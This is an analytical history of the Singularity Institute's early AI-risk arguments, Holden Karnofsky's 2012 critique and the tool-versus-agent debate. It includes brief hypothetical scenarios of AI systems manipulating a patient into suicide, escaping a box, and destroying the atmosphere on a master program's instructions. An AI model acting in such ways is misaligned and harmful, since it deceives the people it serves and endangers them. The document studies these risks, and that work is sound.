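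Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated the danger of learning from examples with a story, quoted from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, about an army project to train a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network did well on photographs it had not seen before, then failed on a fresh set. In the earlier photographs, the pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognize shadows. The story illustrates the problem but is weak evidence for it, because the Dreyfus account does not identify the researchers or the year.

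These thought experiments work well against any short, fixed goal. Muehlhauser and Helm admitted that they had not covered every moral theory, and they invited readers to put any goal they thought was better through the same test. But the bad results depend on a machine that is unstoppable and follows its goal literally, and the paper contains no experiment with a machine.

Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence about people is stronger. In one study, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one, and asked the men to explain their choice. Most of the men did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. In another case, researchers flashed the command "walk" to the right hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres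 could not communicate. He got up, then explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm also cited experiments in which bad smells, fresh bread or feeling clean changed people's moral judgments. These deserve less weight because later attempts to repeat such experiments have often failed.

Neuroscientists had found that the brain values things in more than one way. A habit-based system repeats whatever worked before, and a goal-directed one compares imagined outcomes. Both keep changing with experience, and the value the brain gives an object can depend on whether the person is looking at it or owns it.

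All this is good evidence that people cannot simply dictate their values to a programmer, but much weaker evidence that a machine could not learn them by watching what people do. The argument against learning is the paper's weakest step, resting mostly on the tank story and on the point that a superoptimizer would create situations unlike any in its training.

Muehlhauser and Helm suggested aiming for the values people would have if they knew more and had thought their wishes through, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. They left most of the difficult questions open, including whose values to use, whether different people's values would converge, and whether a machine would keep those values as it changed itself. They did make one testable suggestion, that the goal-directed system in the brain might contain a fairly consistent set of preferences, which the habit-based system hides by interfering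 with people's choices. If so, researchers might be able to extract those preferences from the brain. The suggestion would fail if neuroscientists found that the goal-directed system was as inconsistent as people's behavior.

### A record of past predictions

Muehlhauser and Salamon's claim about timing depended partly on how reliable experts were. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this against past predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers for the Institute, searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

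Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. When a predictor gave a range, Armstrong used the midpoint, and when a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance of AI, he used that year. He did not adjust predictions of slightly weaker or much stronger AI, since the two kinds were about equally common. He had to use his judgment for phrases such as "within thirty years".

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they looked at the data. Psychologists have found that experts do best on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive gets no such feedback. Timing is also harder to predict when the remaining work needs new insight than when it is "grind", meaning steady effort. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove a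 famous conjecture. Many predictors assumed that AI would follow once computers were fast enough, without showing that no new insight was needed.

The predictions disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. In the 55 cases where the predictor's date of death could be estimated, only 12 predictions (22%) fell within five years of it. The evidence was stronger for the second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

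From this they concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI, and that people should be much less certain about any date. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would take eighty years could not have been in that group.

The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error, as Armstrong and Sotala both agreed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Its column for how the predictor had reached the date included the label "expert authority", which was applied to exactly 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as expert. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date could therefore be counted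 as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted a researcher could be counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then divided the predictors by field. AI Impacts, the forecasting project where Grace worked, had done something similar in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It had first removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The table combines the two analyses. The last column gives the median year by which predictors since 2000 claimed that AI was more likely than not.

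| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ a good deal, though the last column is based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, and 6 people in each of the remaining groups. AGI researchers expected AGI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more, or they may have joined the field because they were already optimistic, and these data don't show which.

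Other findings held up better. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the time they expected AI to take, which again counted against the idea that people predict AI will arrive in time to save them from death. Predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead, although the six earliest, from before 1980, were unusually optimistic. People surveyed also tended to give dates roughly a decade later than similar people gave in public statements, as one would expect if people with exciting predictions are more likely to announce them.

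This was the easiest of the four works to contradict, and someone did. Its findings that forecasters disagreed greatly and had little way of learning from their mistakes still stand. They support Muehlhauser and Salamon's refusal to rule out AI this century, but give no reason to think that AI is close.

### Returns on reinvested intelligence

A self-improving machine can reinvest its intelligence in getting more hardware, running faster or improving its algorithms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how large the return on that investment would be, a question Muehlhauser and Salamon had left open.

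He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. The reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down.

Suppose a machine finds an improvement worth one unit, and each unit of improvement lets it find *k* more units in the next round. After *n* rounds, its total gain is (1 − *kⁿ*)/(1 − *k*). The following figures are illustrative, not Yudkowsky's. If *k* is 0.9, the machine gains about 6.5 units in ten rounds and 9.9 in fifty, and it can never gain more than 10. If *k* is 1.1, it gains about 16 units in ten rounds and more than 1,100 in fifty, and its total gain has no limit. Someone who saw only the first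 ten rounds might not guess how far apart the two machines would end up.

The length of each round also matters. About 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the further decay of split atoms. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a machine that has to wait for new chip factories will improve slowly even if its returns are good, while one that can rewrite its own code may not have to wait. Fermi could calculate all this beforehand because he understood uranium. Nobody understood intelligence that well, so Yudkowsky hoped only to find out roughly which kind of growth to expect.

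He described three possibilities:

- **An intelligence fizzle**, with *k* below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so the machine soon stops improving. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain equal to their base-10 logarithm, the first gain is 3 units. Adding those 3 units to the original work raises the gain only to about 3.001, and another round barely changes it.
- **An intelligence combustion**, with *k* slightly above 1. AI speeds up the world economy, but no single machine contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.
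- **An intelligence explosion**, with *k* well above 1 and short rounds. One machine improves itself so quickly that it gets far ahead of everyone else. This was Yudkowsky's own view.

### What happens if the researchers speed up too

Yudkowsky's simplest argument for high returns starts from Moore's law, which he takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Human researchers achieved this while thinking at a constant speed. If the researchers were programs running on the computers they designed, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling. The second doubling would then take 9 months, the third 4.5, and so on. The doubling times add up to 36 months, after which computers would be infinitely fast.

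Yudkowsky did not believe this, because physical limits would stop it. He concluded from it only that faster researchers should make faster progress. He had once asked Kurzweil why his graph showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace even after computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil seemed to suggest that improving chips might get harder as fast as the machines designing them got more capable.

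The disagreement is about how much harder each doubling is than the one before. Suppose each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the last. If the researchers double in speed after each doubling, the next one takes *r*/2 times as long. Yudkowsky argued the point in words, but example figures make it easier to follow.

| Growth in work per doubling (*r*) | Months for the first four doublings | Outcome |
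|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | Runs away after 36 months |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | Runs away after 72 months |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Continues at the old pace |
| 3 | 18, 27, 40.5, 60.75 | Slows down |

Kurzweil's answer amounts to saying that *r* is 2. Yudkowsky replied that any such claim has to fit the past. If *r* were 2 and human effort had stayed the same, the doublings would have taken 18, 36 and then 72 months, which did not happen. In fact Intel kept putting more researchers and money into each generation of chips, but the chips improved faster than the spending rose, which would put *r* between 1 and 2. This favors Yudkowsky, as long as the trend continues and nothing else holds the researchers up. Factories and physical experiments might, because they do not speed up when the people planning them think faster.

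Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. A machine that could improve its code by 0.1% every hour, with each gain building on the last, would be thousands of times better after a year, so it would have little reason to spend that year building a factory to become a hundred times better.

### Evidence from brains, chess and science

Yudkowsky drew his main evidence that intelligence does not get exponentially harder to increase from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection kept making useful improvements to the brain, even though it works by trial and error and cannot plan ahead. A mind that could direct its own improvement, and got better at doing so, ought to make similar gains faster.

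He drew a more subtle argument from the size of the brain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better algorithms must therefore have made a larger brain worth the extra energy, just as people sometimes spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper.

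The argument is clever but yields no figure for *k*. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably comes from better algorithms rather than brain size, and the fossils do not show how much either contributed. Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened among human ancestors, in which case progress could have stayed steady even as further improvements became harder. The weakest part of his case is the move from evolution to machine design, because problems that were easy for evolution need not be easy for engineers.

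Other evidence was mixed. In chess, each doubling of a computer's speed adds only a roughly constant amount to its rating, which looks like evidence against an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms brought much larger gains. Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on a computer doing 2.4 billion operations a second, while IBM's Deep Blue had reached about 2,700 with 11.8 billion. The number of scientific papers had grown exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that adding researchers made each of them less productive for social reasons. Another explanation he mentioned, that the easier discoveries come first, would count against his view.

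He thought a good theory should explain all of these cases at once, since they had all happened, instead of being based on whichever one looked most like AI.

### Hanson's curves and Yudkowsky's causes

Hanson preferred what he called the outside view, which means judging a new case by the record of similar ones. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step. For AI, Hanson looked at earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. From these he estimated that another jump might come within a century and that the economy might then take between a week and a month to double.

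Yudkowsky answered with an idea from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the US central bank tried to exploit it, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. A pattern can break when its causes change, and Yudkowsky thought that replacing human brains with improvable machines was that sort of change. He also complained that people picked different sets of similar cases. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one person in an online discussion chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true.

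Hanson had already objected, in a 2008 blog post that Yudkowsky quoted, that it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions. He wanted people to test them first on subjects they already knew well. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. In a comment on a draft, Hanson also said that leaving smarter minds out of a model did not mean he thought they were unimportant, since every model leaves things out. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission would make Hanson's estimates too low.

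A slower process might be dangerous too. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a later defense against philosophical critics, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that is nearly as worrying for safety and has much better arguments for it. If that is right, Muehlhauser and Salamon did not need Yudkowsky's fastest scenario to make their case.

Yudkowsky's paper comes closest to what Kruel had asked for, because he wanted each side to write down its growth curves and say which history had already ruled out. He did not do this himself, calling it an open problem, and he admitted that his own predictions were vague, whereas Hanson had given a doubling time that someone could eventually check. Yudkowsky's clearest prediction was that a self-improving machine would either get stuck without outside help or take off rapidly, with only a narrow range between. Many years of steady,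 substantial self-improvement would count against that, though he left some room for this outcome by adding that a machine in the narrow range would still be moving towards takeoff.

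## Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique and the Institute's replies

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. GiveWell had mostly confined itself to areas such as international aid, but a new branch, GiveWell Labs, could consider any cause, and people kept asking about the Institute. Karnofsky also argued that the Institute's ideas, if accepted, would make an AI catastrophe more likely, and that donors would probably help its mission more by keeping their money than by giving it to the Institute.

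Before the essay appeared, Muehlhauser read a draft and wrote that its complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky counted this candor in the Institute's favor, but donors still had no written answer. That summer Yudkowsky replied on tool AI, and Muehlhauser replied to the rest in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*.

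### Would a checked proof be enough?

Karnofsky's first objection was that the Institute could achieve nearly everything it hoped for and still face a more than 90% chance of disaster. By disaster he meant a result about as bad as one from an AI that nobody had tried to make "Friendly." He imagined the Institute building a vastly superhuman AI with a Friendly utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the AI tries to maximize. Before switching it on, the staff would have a formal argument that the function was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people would have checked it.

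He admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. His best illustration was cryptography, an example from the LessWrong commenter Wei Dai. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers still prove that a scheme is secure, then discover a mistake in the proof or find that their definition of "secure" left something out. Another commenter later listed ways a correct proof can fail to protect anyone. The proof may assume a reliable source of random numbers that the real computer lacks, or an attacker may recover the secret key by timing the computer's calculations.

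Karnofsky thought a Friendly AI could go wrong in still more ways. The programmers might express their values perfectly and find that those values were catastrophic. Or the values might be fine, but the AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed a great deal. Cryptographers can repair a scheme after somebody breaks it, but by the Institute's own account, people would get no second try with an AI of this kind. Karnofsky therefore wanted experiments before anyone relied on the theory.

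Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard and added difficulties of his own. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its ideas of what the world is made of. The most careful researchers alive might not be clever enough. The whole idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent, because there is not yet any evidence that an agent can stably pursue fixed preferences about the world, whereas the human brain is evidence that general intelligence is possible. He concluded that the objection depended on tool AI. If tools were no safer, Karnofsky had shown only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk but not remove it, which the Institute had always said. Karnofsky disagreed, writing that even if tool AI failed, there might be other safer approaches that nobody had thought of and that later technology might make possible.

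Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 excellent checkers would miss something fatal nine times out of ten. Human wishes are more complicated than they look, he argued, but the brain is finite and so is the list of traps. He also denied that the Institute expected a proof to guarantee safety. Proving that a self-modifying AI will keep its goals only gives the project a chance of working. Most of the work, in his view, is choosing the right thing to prove, because most goals that look reasonable at first would kill everyone even if the AI kept them faithfully.

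He was right that the 90% figure had little support. But his defense also shows how little of the work outsiders could check. Mathematicians can tell whether a proof is valid, but they have no comparable method for telling whether it proves the right theorem. The cryptographers Wei Dai described often chose the wrong theorem to prove.

### Google Maps and the idea of a tool

Karnofsky had worked out much of his second objection a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with Tallinn that the two published together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He asked why a computer that could calculate the consequences of each possible action could not just report them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself had to be safe, because a powerful enough machine might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or test its answer.

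Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight without rewriting their own code, and that the same might happen with prediction once somebody understood how to turn data into forecasts. Tallinn had not considered this and thought about it for a day. He then wrote that if such a program could not predict the effects of changing its own code, it was hardly more powerful than its makers. If it could predict them and made the changes, the result was an ordinary intelligence explosion. If it could predict them but did not make the changes, the situation was unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked it what to do and then did it. He imagined a master program that repeatedly asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

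Karnofsky agreed that this machine would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to take over the world. He doubted that research on Friendliness would make much difference by then. Tallinn accepted that, but thought the research might help someone build a Friendly AI first.

They also disagreed about which kind of machine would come first. Tallinn thought it easier to let early versions of a program develop later ones. Karnofsky answered that the program would need some way to tell a better version of itself from a worse one. For general intelligence, that seemed to require either a perfect simulation of the world or an understanding of intelligence so good that people could write the finished program directly. He pointed out that people had written the best chess programs themselves rather than having a program learn from the rules alone. In 2017 DeepMind's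 AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. This weakens his chess example, but he had allowed that a program could do this in a game whose rules programmers fully understand.

In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky used Google Maps to explain what he meant by a tool. The software scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the user ask for another. It has no goal that tricking anyone would serve. He then compared the instructions for an agent with those for a tool. An agent calculates which action would most increase some quantity, given its data, and takes that action. A tool makes the same calculation but summarizes the result for a person, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculating from the acting, they can always choose to build the tool.

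Karnofsky expected AGI to be a tool by default, since nearly all existing software either was one or could easily be made into one. He thought a tool AGI might help researchers design a Friendly agent and test its goals before they let it act. Tool AGI also differed from the "Oracle AI" that the Institute sometimes discussed, which was usually an agent confined to a box, with its own goals and reasons to escape.

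Karnofsky was bothered that the Institute had hardly written about AI built as a tool rather than an agent. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter mentions a machine that only answers questions, but refers readers to a paper that treats such a machine as a confined agent. Supporters also sent him to a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the claim that advanced AIs will have certain goals. Omohundro had defined artificial intelligence as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them. Karnofsky's complaint was fair, because a definition cannot show that people will build only agents.

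### Yudkowsky's answer on tools

Yudkowsky started from a short program that Karnofsky had sketched for Tallinn. It goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score. No computer can do this for a hard problem because there are far too many actions. Even route planners don't check every route. It took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in at most 20. A machine that outperformed humans at such problems would need to do original research and write new code, so it would be much more complex than a map program.

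The reporting step is also hard. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. The obvious remedy is to ask for plans that people will understand, but the machine must then predict how people will react to what it tells them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will certainly die soon. It has predicted that he will believe this and kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

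In this example the machine chooses its words for their effect on the patient, whereas Karnofsky's tool is supposed only to summarize a calculation it has already made. Yudkowsky's real claim was that nobody knew how to write such a summary of a superhuman plan safely, and that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. That is a good reason to doubt that tools are easy to build, but it does not show that they are as dangerous as agents. Elsewhere in the discussion, Yudkowsky said he did not completely deny a difference in safety. He also admitted that he had made little progress in working out exactly what people gain by requiring a human to approve a machine's suggestions.

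Yudkowsky also argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same experts as building a safe agent, people who can look at the mathematics of an AI and see what it would do in the world, so the Institute's work would not be wasted if Karnofsky was right. He added that the Institute's silence about tools should not alarm Karnofsky, because they were not the obvious solution. Minsky and Good had not proposed them, and the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gives three and a half pages to the risks of AI and Friendly AI without mentioning tools. Much software also acts without human approval, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mixture or trade shares within microseconds.

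A system administrator in the comments gave an example of how a tool becomes an agent. When he wants something done, he first writes a program that gives him an answer, and once its answers are reliable, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser made a corresponding point about AGI, arguing that even if six careful teams build tools, a seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world.

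Karnofsky had anticipated this in the essay, arguing that a team that ignores ordinary caution to win a race will probably ignore Friendliness theory too, since using it would slow the team down. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply depends on whether making an agent Friendly is slow and takes many resources. It would fail if the theory became easy enough to apply that even a team in a hurry would use it, though the Institute had not shown that it could achieve this.

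The two men then tried to make the dispute more exact by discussing AIXI, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Karnofsky asked whether people could use something like it as a tool, taking its predictions and choosing the actions themselves. Yudkowsky said AIXI would not work for this because it considers every program that might explain its observations, and those programs predict only what its sensors will register next. He said nobody could look inside the programs and find a description of the world, or tell AIXI to care about something outside its sensors. He called this an unsolved problem even for a goal as modest as making a certain moving pattern in the Game of Life, a very simple grid world.

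Karnofsky answered that he could not read the raw calculations of Google Maps either, but the map on the screen made them clear. He said software developers had overcome this sort of difficulty many times, seldom by proving a program safe before running it. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and a user would struggle to find out why it recommended a film. He expected that keeping parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers might be 30% of the difficulty of building it. Karnofsky suspected that the prizewinners had good ways of seeing what their program was doing, and asked for examples of software that developers had needed to prove safe before running. A commenter suggested cryptographic software and the space shuttle's navigation code.

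These are real cases, but their designers knew what the software had to do. Neither man had an example close to AGI, so each extended the kind of software he found most similar. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, credits Karnofsky with introducing tool AI and raises more worries about machines that only answer questions. Such a machine might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Both worries assume that the machine is trying to be right. Tallinn had written in 2011 that a question-answering machine might have the implicit goal of making its answers true, but Karnofsky thought a tool would have no such goal.

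### A scenario with many parts

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on more conditions than it first appeared to. He doubted that AGI would arrive in one jump. Specialized programs already beat people in many fields and were spreading to others. By the time AGI came, they might have made people so much better at preparing for it that earlier theory would be useless. The distinction between intelligence and Friendliness might also disappear in practice. The programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, seemed to have judged its intelligence by whether it answered as a well-informed person would. If engineers built AGI in the same way, they might build in much of what people want as they went.

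Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsense. This estimate is about whether the theory will matter at all, while his earlier one is about what happens if somebody uses it to build an all-powerful agent. Because the two are compatible, he could call the Institute's approach dangerous and still expect its work to have no effect.

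He had made a similar point to Tallinn, comparing the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. He said this made him feel like someone with a terminal illness, for whom doing nothing is worse than starting too early. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, objected that there might be no bomb, that it might look quite different from what people expected, and that trying to defuse it might set it off.

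Muehlhauser replied that the Institute's case did not depend on its most detailed scenario. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and modify, but would not necessarily do what people like. Research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and it should start now because it might take a long time. This argument did not require a machine that improves itself overnight. He also described a "computing overhang", in which the hardware for AGI exists long before anyone writes the software. One AI could then become ten billion as fast as computers could copy it. He, Shulman, Beckstead and Paul Christiano had outlined a fuller version of the argument but lacked the resources to write it up.

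He also said that Karnofsky had misunderstood what a team working on Friendly AI would do. The team would develop the expertise to tell which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than commit to one design and hope that the world turned out to suit it. One reader found this unsettling because it sounded like a way to avoid saying anything specific. Muehlhauser asked whether committing to one approach so early would not be worse. The reader answered that the unsettling thing was to be at an early stage after more than ten years.

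Karnofsky saw three possible missions in the replies: to build a Friendly AGI, to develop a theory of Friendliness for others to use, or to reduce the risks of AGI in any way that worked. He accepted that several of his criticisms had less force against the third, broader mission, but argued that a broader mission calls for stronger evidence of ability. When a group promises to do whatever reduces the risk, donors have much less to check its results against than if it had promised a theory of safe utility functions, so they have to be confident in its people.

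Muehlhauser had named three achievements: the Sequences, the Singularity Summit, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction about clear thinking. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not find them sufficient. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky seemed to think the Institute only had to compare well with other groups working on AI risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for money. Wei Dai asked him to describe an organization that would pass his test for the broad mission, and to estimate the chance that one would appear within five or ten years if donors withheld their money. This was a good question, because a standard that no real group could meet would rule out ever funding the work.

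### The complaints about the organization

The second half of the essay is about the Institute's people. Karnofsky had read a very large proportion of what the Institute had published and had found no clear response to any of his three objections. Because one of the Institute's main aims was to make people aware of the risk, he took its weak arguments as evidence about its competence. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He said that the staff and FHI had worked out far more in conversation than they had written down. Donors could not evaluate any such unwritten work, and he said that Bostrom's forthcoming book would take at least two years to write and would cover very little of it.

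Karnofsky also thought that claims this important, if well argued, should have won more impressive endorsements. He doubted that the Institute's best-known supporters agreed with it. Thiel seemed to favor faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser admitted that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it had not tried very hard to get them. He pointed out that Russell and Norvig's textbook discusses the work of Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

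Karnofsky had already complained about feedback loops in February 2011. He now welcomed the strategic plan and monthly reports, but found their goals either very basic, such as a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. He also repeated his call for marketable inventions in harmless fields. Muehlhauser replied that such products would distract from the mission, and that forecasts about the next thirty years cannot give quick feedback. But he agreed that the Institute should test itself wherever it could, and mentioned FHI's reviewed papers and awards as the sort of recognition a similar group had earned.

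Karnofsky also questioned the belief, common among staff and supporters, that they reasoned better than other people. He liked the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them, but he compared them to enjoyable, sensible essays about what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the writer could play. He thought the best evidence of superior rationality would be success of some kind, such as a profitable company, a major prize or a clear innovation. Without such success, he thought, the belief was probably wishful thinking, and it gave the staff an excuse to dismiss anyone who disagreed. Yudkowsky had dismissed Kruel's doubting friends this way in 2010.

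Muehlhauser replied that rationality, as cognitive scientists measure it, predicts success only weakly. Karnofsky thought it would predict success strongly among people with enough money and education. Muehlhauser answered that the studies had already been about privileged Westerners. But he conceded that people at the Institute, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" many times in running the organization.

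Karnofsky observed that the Institute wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness but seemed to spend most of its time on other things. Its core staff wrote LessWrong posts and taught people to reason, and Yudkowsky was writing books for the general public. The Institute published little for the size of its staff. Muehlhauser said that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a large enough pool of interested people to include some exceptional mathematicians. The Institute had needed to build a movement to get either. This explains the low output but does not show that the team could do the research once it had the money.

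Karnofsky's last complaint was about the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the Institute, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. He considered the theft a major failure of hiring, financial controls or both, and had not seen a satisfactory public explanation. According to commenters, the suspect was a contractor whose job required access to the accounts. They also reported that Vassar had sent an email about the theft in December 2009, saying that the Institute had trusted someone who took advantage of it and that legal action limited what he could say. One commenter said that a criminal case followed and that the Institute had not recovered most of the money.

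The Institute said its board had reported the theft even though it expected the news to hurt the Institute, partly because people who steal from charities typically steal from several before one is willing to face the embarrassment of prosecuting. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody. Reporting the theft was honest, but only the controls and an audit could show donors that their money was safer. Muehlhauser was hiring a bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for an outside audit, and he promised to honor any donation earmarked for one.

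Karnofsky also praised the people at the Institute. He thought they sincerely wanted to help the world and cared more about being right than about being polite, and he regarded Muehlhauser and Helm as a step forward. Neither side defended the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Karnofsky considered it a form of Pascal's Mugging, and Muehlhauser said that the Institute put the chance of a large impact well above tiny.

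### What would change his mind

Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the Institute officially approved. Muehlhauser approved three, totaling 13,940 words: his own long reply, his comment on recent reforms, and Yudkowsky's answer on tools. Karnofsky said he was unlikely to form a positive view of the Institute's work unless the Institute clearly answered his three main objections or changed its position. He said more impressive achievements or endorsements could also change his view, and that clear public statements from Thiel and Kurzweil supporting the work on Friendliness would change it somewhat.

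The replies settled some small points. Karnofsky had suggested that people who cared about human extinction could put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could later recommend grants. Muehlhauser warned that the firm running such a fund might overrule them, then looked into it and agreed this was unlikely. On the larger questions, Karnofsky thanked both men for thoughtful answers and kept his position, though by 2016 he had changed his mind about much of it.

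### Papers, proofs and results

Better papers could address several of Karnofsky's complaints. The Institute could explain in print why it expected agents rather than tools, state which parts of its scenario were essential, and say which of his three missions it had chosen. It could also publish arguments its staff had so far made only in conversation. This would increase its output and show whether its reasoning was as weak as he thought. Experts who read the papers and agreed with them might then endorse the Institute's work, but the Institute could not secure endorsements by itself.

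Mathematics offered a better test of the team's technical ability. Yudkowsky believed that researchers could prove something useful about a machine that rewrites itself, and that working on such problems took rare skills. If the staff stated one of these problems exactly and solved it, any competent mathematician could check the result, whatever their view of the Singularity. Such work would also suit the narrow mission, which Karnofsky considered easiest to evaluate. It could do little to answer his first objection, however, because a theorem could not show that its assumptions fit a real machine or that the staff had chosen the right thing to prove.

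Answering the remaining complaints required evidence from outside the Institute's own writing. An auditor could examine its accounts, and practical success could support its claims about rationality. The rest depends on what happens when people build AI: whether tools stay tools, whether programmers build Friendliness in without noticing, and whether theory written in 2012 suits the resulting machines. Muehlhauser had already ruled out AI experiments for the time being, so the Institute would have to wait for evidence from machines that others built.

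## The first workshop, the new name and the choice of mathematics

Six months after Karnofsky's essay, the Institute brought in three people with mathematical training to work with Yudkowsky for a week on one precise problem. The group got further than the staff had expected. By the following April, the Institute had sold its annual conference, changed its name and made mathematics its main line of research.

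### Four people for a week

The workshop ran from 11 to 18 November 2012 at the Institute's office in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky's guests were Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. All three already sympathized with the Institute. Herreshoff had worked with it from time to time since 2007, and Christiano had helped Muehlhauser outline the case for worrying about AI. The group worked on a problem that came from a theorem in logic, which seems to stop a machine from proving that it can trust an improved version of itself. The Institute told supporters in December that its staff mostly wanted to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. They gave the group only a small chance of a significant result.

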